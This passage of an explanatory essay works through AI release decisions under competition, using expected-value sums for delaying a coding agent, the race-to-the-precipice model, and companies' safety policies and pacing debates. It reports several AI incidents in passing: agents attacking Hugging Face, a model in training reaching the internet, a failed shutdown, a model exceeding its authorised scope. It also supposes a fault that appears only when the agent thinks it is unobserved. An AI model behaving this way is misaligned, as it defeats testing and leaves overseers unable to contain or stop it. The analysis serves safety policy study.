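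The choice should depend on how much the regulator could still do after a mistake. For the coding agent's limited release, disclosure is probably enough if the regulator can also inspect the evidence behind the summaries, since the company can stop the agent within two days and its 20 customers can sue. The case for requiring approval is strongest for open weights, because neither a fine nor a court order can bring back the copies. But to prevent an attack during testing, like the one on Hugging Face, a regulator would need the right to inspect a company's training runs and internal tests while they are under way, and staff who could recognise warning signs in the records.

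## Deciding on release while rivals are releasing

The law lets the company decide when to release its coding agent. It could start selling now, four weeks before its rival, or spend those weeks on more tests.

### What four more weeks of testing are worth

Let *p* be the chance that the agent has a serious fault nobody has found yet (not, as before, the share of tasks that go wrong). Let *d* be the chance that four more weeks of testing would find such a fault, *H* the harm the company would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the delay. Waiting pays when

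*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 2 per cent, *H* is $5 billion and *C* is $40 million. Waiting breaks even if the tests have a 40 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the chance is 50 per cent, waiting is worth $50 million, so the company should wait. If it is 20 per cent, waiting is worth only $20 million, so the company should release.

A delay therefore helps only if the tests run during it can find the fault. If the fault appears only when the agent is sure that nobody is testing it, *d* may be close to zero, and four more weeks of the same tests would achieve almost nothing, however dangerous the fault is. Before asking for a delay, the engineers should say how they would use the time. They could again estimate *d* by planting faults.

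The company also doesn't have to commit to all four weeks at once. If each week of testing is equally likely to catch a fault that earlier weeks missed, a 50 per cent chance of catching it over four weeks means about 16 per cent a week. The first week is then worth $15.9 million, the second $13.4 million, the third $11.3 million and the fourth $9.5 million. At a cost of $10 million a week, the company should stop testing after three weeks unless the results have made it more worried.

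These sums count all the harm, whoever suffers it. A company that expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm will value the four weeks at $10 million instead of $50 million, and will release at once. Waiting would be worthwhile for the company only if it expected to pay for more than 80 per cent of the harm. Companies that pay for only part of the harm will therefore tend to wait too little.

The company may also misjudge the cost of waiting. If half of the $40 million is business that the rival would pick up, the public loses only the other $20 million. But if each task is worth $1 more to customers than they pay, a four-week delay also costs them $28 million. The total cost to the public would then be $48 million, so waiting would only just be worthwhile.

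### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each of the *n* teams has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

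A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is high, a team gains little by neglecting safety, because differences in skill usually decide the race.

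Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*. Every team therefore chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more.

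If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level *s* to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.9 means a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give in three cases:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
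|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all three cases, because a team that can't tell whether the race is close has less reason to take risks. But more information doesn't always add danger. In the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that know everyone's.

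### How well the model fits today's market

The model has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. If the company with the coding agent is four weeks late, it loses sales but can still compete. That should make the company less reckless than a team in the model. The difference would shrink if AI systems began building their own successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

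The market may also be more dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests. They assume that a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, which is not true of a company that pays for only part of the harm.

In the model, a team's only reward for safety is also a lower chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that responsible practices can also help a company recruit. When recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. This is his account of his own company's influence, but a bank would plausibly pay more for a coding agent that is less likely to damage its software.

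The finding about information concerns what teams know of one another's capabilities, not their precautions. A company that learns its rival is nearly ready to release may cut its own testing short. If it learns that the rival is still testing thoroughly, it may feel able to do the same. Outside evaluators can reveal both capabilities and precautions. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* mentions that METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That could prompt a rival to hurry, although the public has good reason to want to know it. The coding company could apply the model's finding without giving up much by letting outsiders check its safety tests while keeping its release date private.

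### Rivals in the companies' own policies

Nine of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting a release but not development. A promise to stop is hard to keep if rivals carry on, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known one two months after METR's comparison.

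Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports.

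Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the race model, in which the leading team can prioritize safety only when it is well ahead. The policy has changed several times since, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

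Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability, and also during development for a model with Critical capability. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This clause may not last, because Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

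Anthropic's reasoning applies more strongly to a long pause than to a short delay. A developer that stopped for two years might well lose its best researchers and its influence. If the company with the coding agent waited four weeks, it would release at the same time as its rival and lose only its head start.

Clauses like OpenAI's also depend on accurate information about rivals. Suppose two companies have such clauses, and each has a 10 per cent chance, before any given release, of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards. After five releases each, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one has relaxed its own rules by mistake. The other would then have a real reason to follow. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment helps because it gives the rival a chance to correct the error.

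### Between release and refusal

The coding company could also offer its agent to the 20 customers while it keeps testing. Suppose their use of the agent raises the chance of finding the fault from 50 to 60 per cent, and their payments reduce the cost of waiting from $40 million to $30 million. The 20 customers account for 1 per cent of the tasks, so if the agent is faulty, the harm during these weeks might be 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million. At a 2 per cent chance of a fault, the expected loss is $1 million.

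The limited release is then worth $60 million − $1 million − $30 million = $29 million more than an immediate public release, while waiting without any release is worth only $10 million more. This assumes that harm grows with the number of tasks. If the agent could break out of a customer's systems and do the full $5 billion of damage in a single task, the limited release would lose most of its advantage.

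In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and then to more customers. According to Axios, the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, while a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. These restrictions let some defenders use those capabilities before most attackers can, but they don't reduce the risk that the model causes harm inside OpenAI or that someone steals it.

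Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. If every company did this, the public would be safer from misuse. But the companies would be using ever more capable models internally, where outsiders are least likely to notice a problem.

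OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving a public release planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests had already found the fault, so *p* was effectively 100 per cent. If the coding company knew that its agent had a fault that would do $100 million of damage over the next four weeks, it should hold the agent back even at a cost of $40 million. The earlier calculation is difficult mostly because the company does not know whether the fault exists.

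Both companies have also slowed the work that comes before a release:

| Measure in 2026 | Reason | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Agents' attack on Hugging Face | Models already on sale |
| OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | Models already on sale |
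| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks | More time for safeguards and security | Use of its existing models |
| Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one | Caution about models that advance the frontier | Models already on sale |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | To slow AI's improvement of itself | Research with older models |

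Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic chose its delay although no incident forced it to, and that it may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. In its February policy, the company had argued against pausing alone. It seems to have found that it can manage a pause of several weeks.

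A pause should be judged by what the company does with it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a system that can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be a clear improvement on September's failed shutdown, though the figure is OpenAI's own. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, but that count is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others will follow. That is better evidence of a change in priorities, because those people can't improve capabilities at the same time.

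Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic went public in November, and Global News reports that its shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 in the week before it announced the delay. On the day of the announcement, they were up about 10 per cent at $101.10. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the fear that investors will always punish a delay.

### The case for slowing down together

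In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two new reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

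Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of that time. Those models could not act coherently on their own and could hardly deceive anyone. Current models do show how things go wrong, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He supports a slowdown now because he expects the time to reveal more, which is the same lesson as in the delay calculation.

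Amodei also thinks the companies should wait together, and the coding company's case shows why. Suppose it would bear half the harm from a fault, so that four weeks of testing are worth $25 million to it. If it waits alone, it loses its head start and $40 million, which leaves it $15 million worse off. If the rival also agrees to wait four weeks, the company keeps its head start and might lose only $10 million, which would leave it $15 million better off. But each company would gain by breaking the agreement and releasing early, so each needs a way to check on the other. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to do this.

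Agreements between competitors to delay products can break competition law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all expressed support, but their support did not commit their companies to a particular pace.

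Employees of the leading companies have also written an open letter on the subject. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes warnings from industry employees who fear that the newest models are already becoming too powerful to control. Employees see tests that outsiders don't, so their fear is some evidence of danger, but outsiders can't check the warnings without seeing those tests too.

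By November Amodei wanted a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could also block the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. He proposed no figures for the capability levels. An agency would have to decide how much safer a more capable model must be, and there is no agreed way yet to measure that.

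### Objections to pacing

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese critics objected too. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Each government has some reason to fear that the other would use a slowdown to get ahead.

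Amodei shares part of Trump's concern. He does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first, and he would restrict China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. His argument depends on how large the American lead is. If Chinese companies were six months behind, a six-week delay would not let them overtake, but a year's delay might. Alberto and Mowshowitz both think the lead is large enough to allow some caution.

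Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that companies can be careful without an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's delay could serve as another example. These cases show that a company will sometimes wait when it judges the losses from waiting acceptable, but not that it will wait long enough when most of the harm would fall on others.

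A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a million people would die because a year's delay made cures arrive later. That would be terrible, but the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. This reasoning doesn't support a delay that fails to reduce the risk. It also matters much less for the coding agent, because delaying its release by four weeks would mostly cost money.

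Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if an AI that nobody can stop is six generations of models away, Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would gain 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The six generations are a guess, and a company could keep making progress with its older models during each wait. Even so, the gap between what Amodei recommends and what Anthropic does alone is large. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and may extend the period.

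Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to improve its standards. He argues that competing for the lead also makes other companies go faster, and he considers even the best current standards badly inadequate. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

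The race model gives Häggström some support, because in most cases the danger falls with fewer teams. But the teams in the model differ only in capability, while Anthropic claims to be more careful than its competitors. If Anthropic is more careful, its departure could leave the race to companies that take greater risks. If its models are about as dangerous as its competitors' models, it has little reason to think that staying in the race makes anyone safer.
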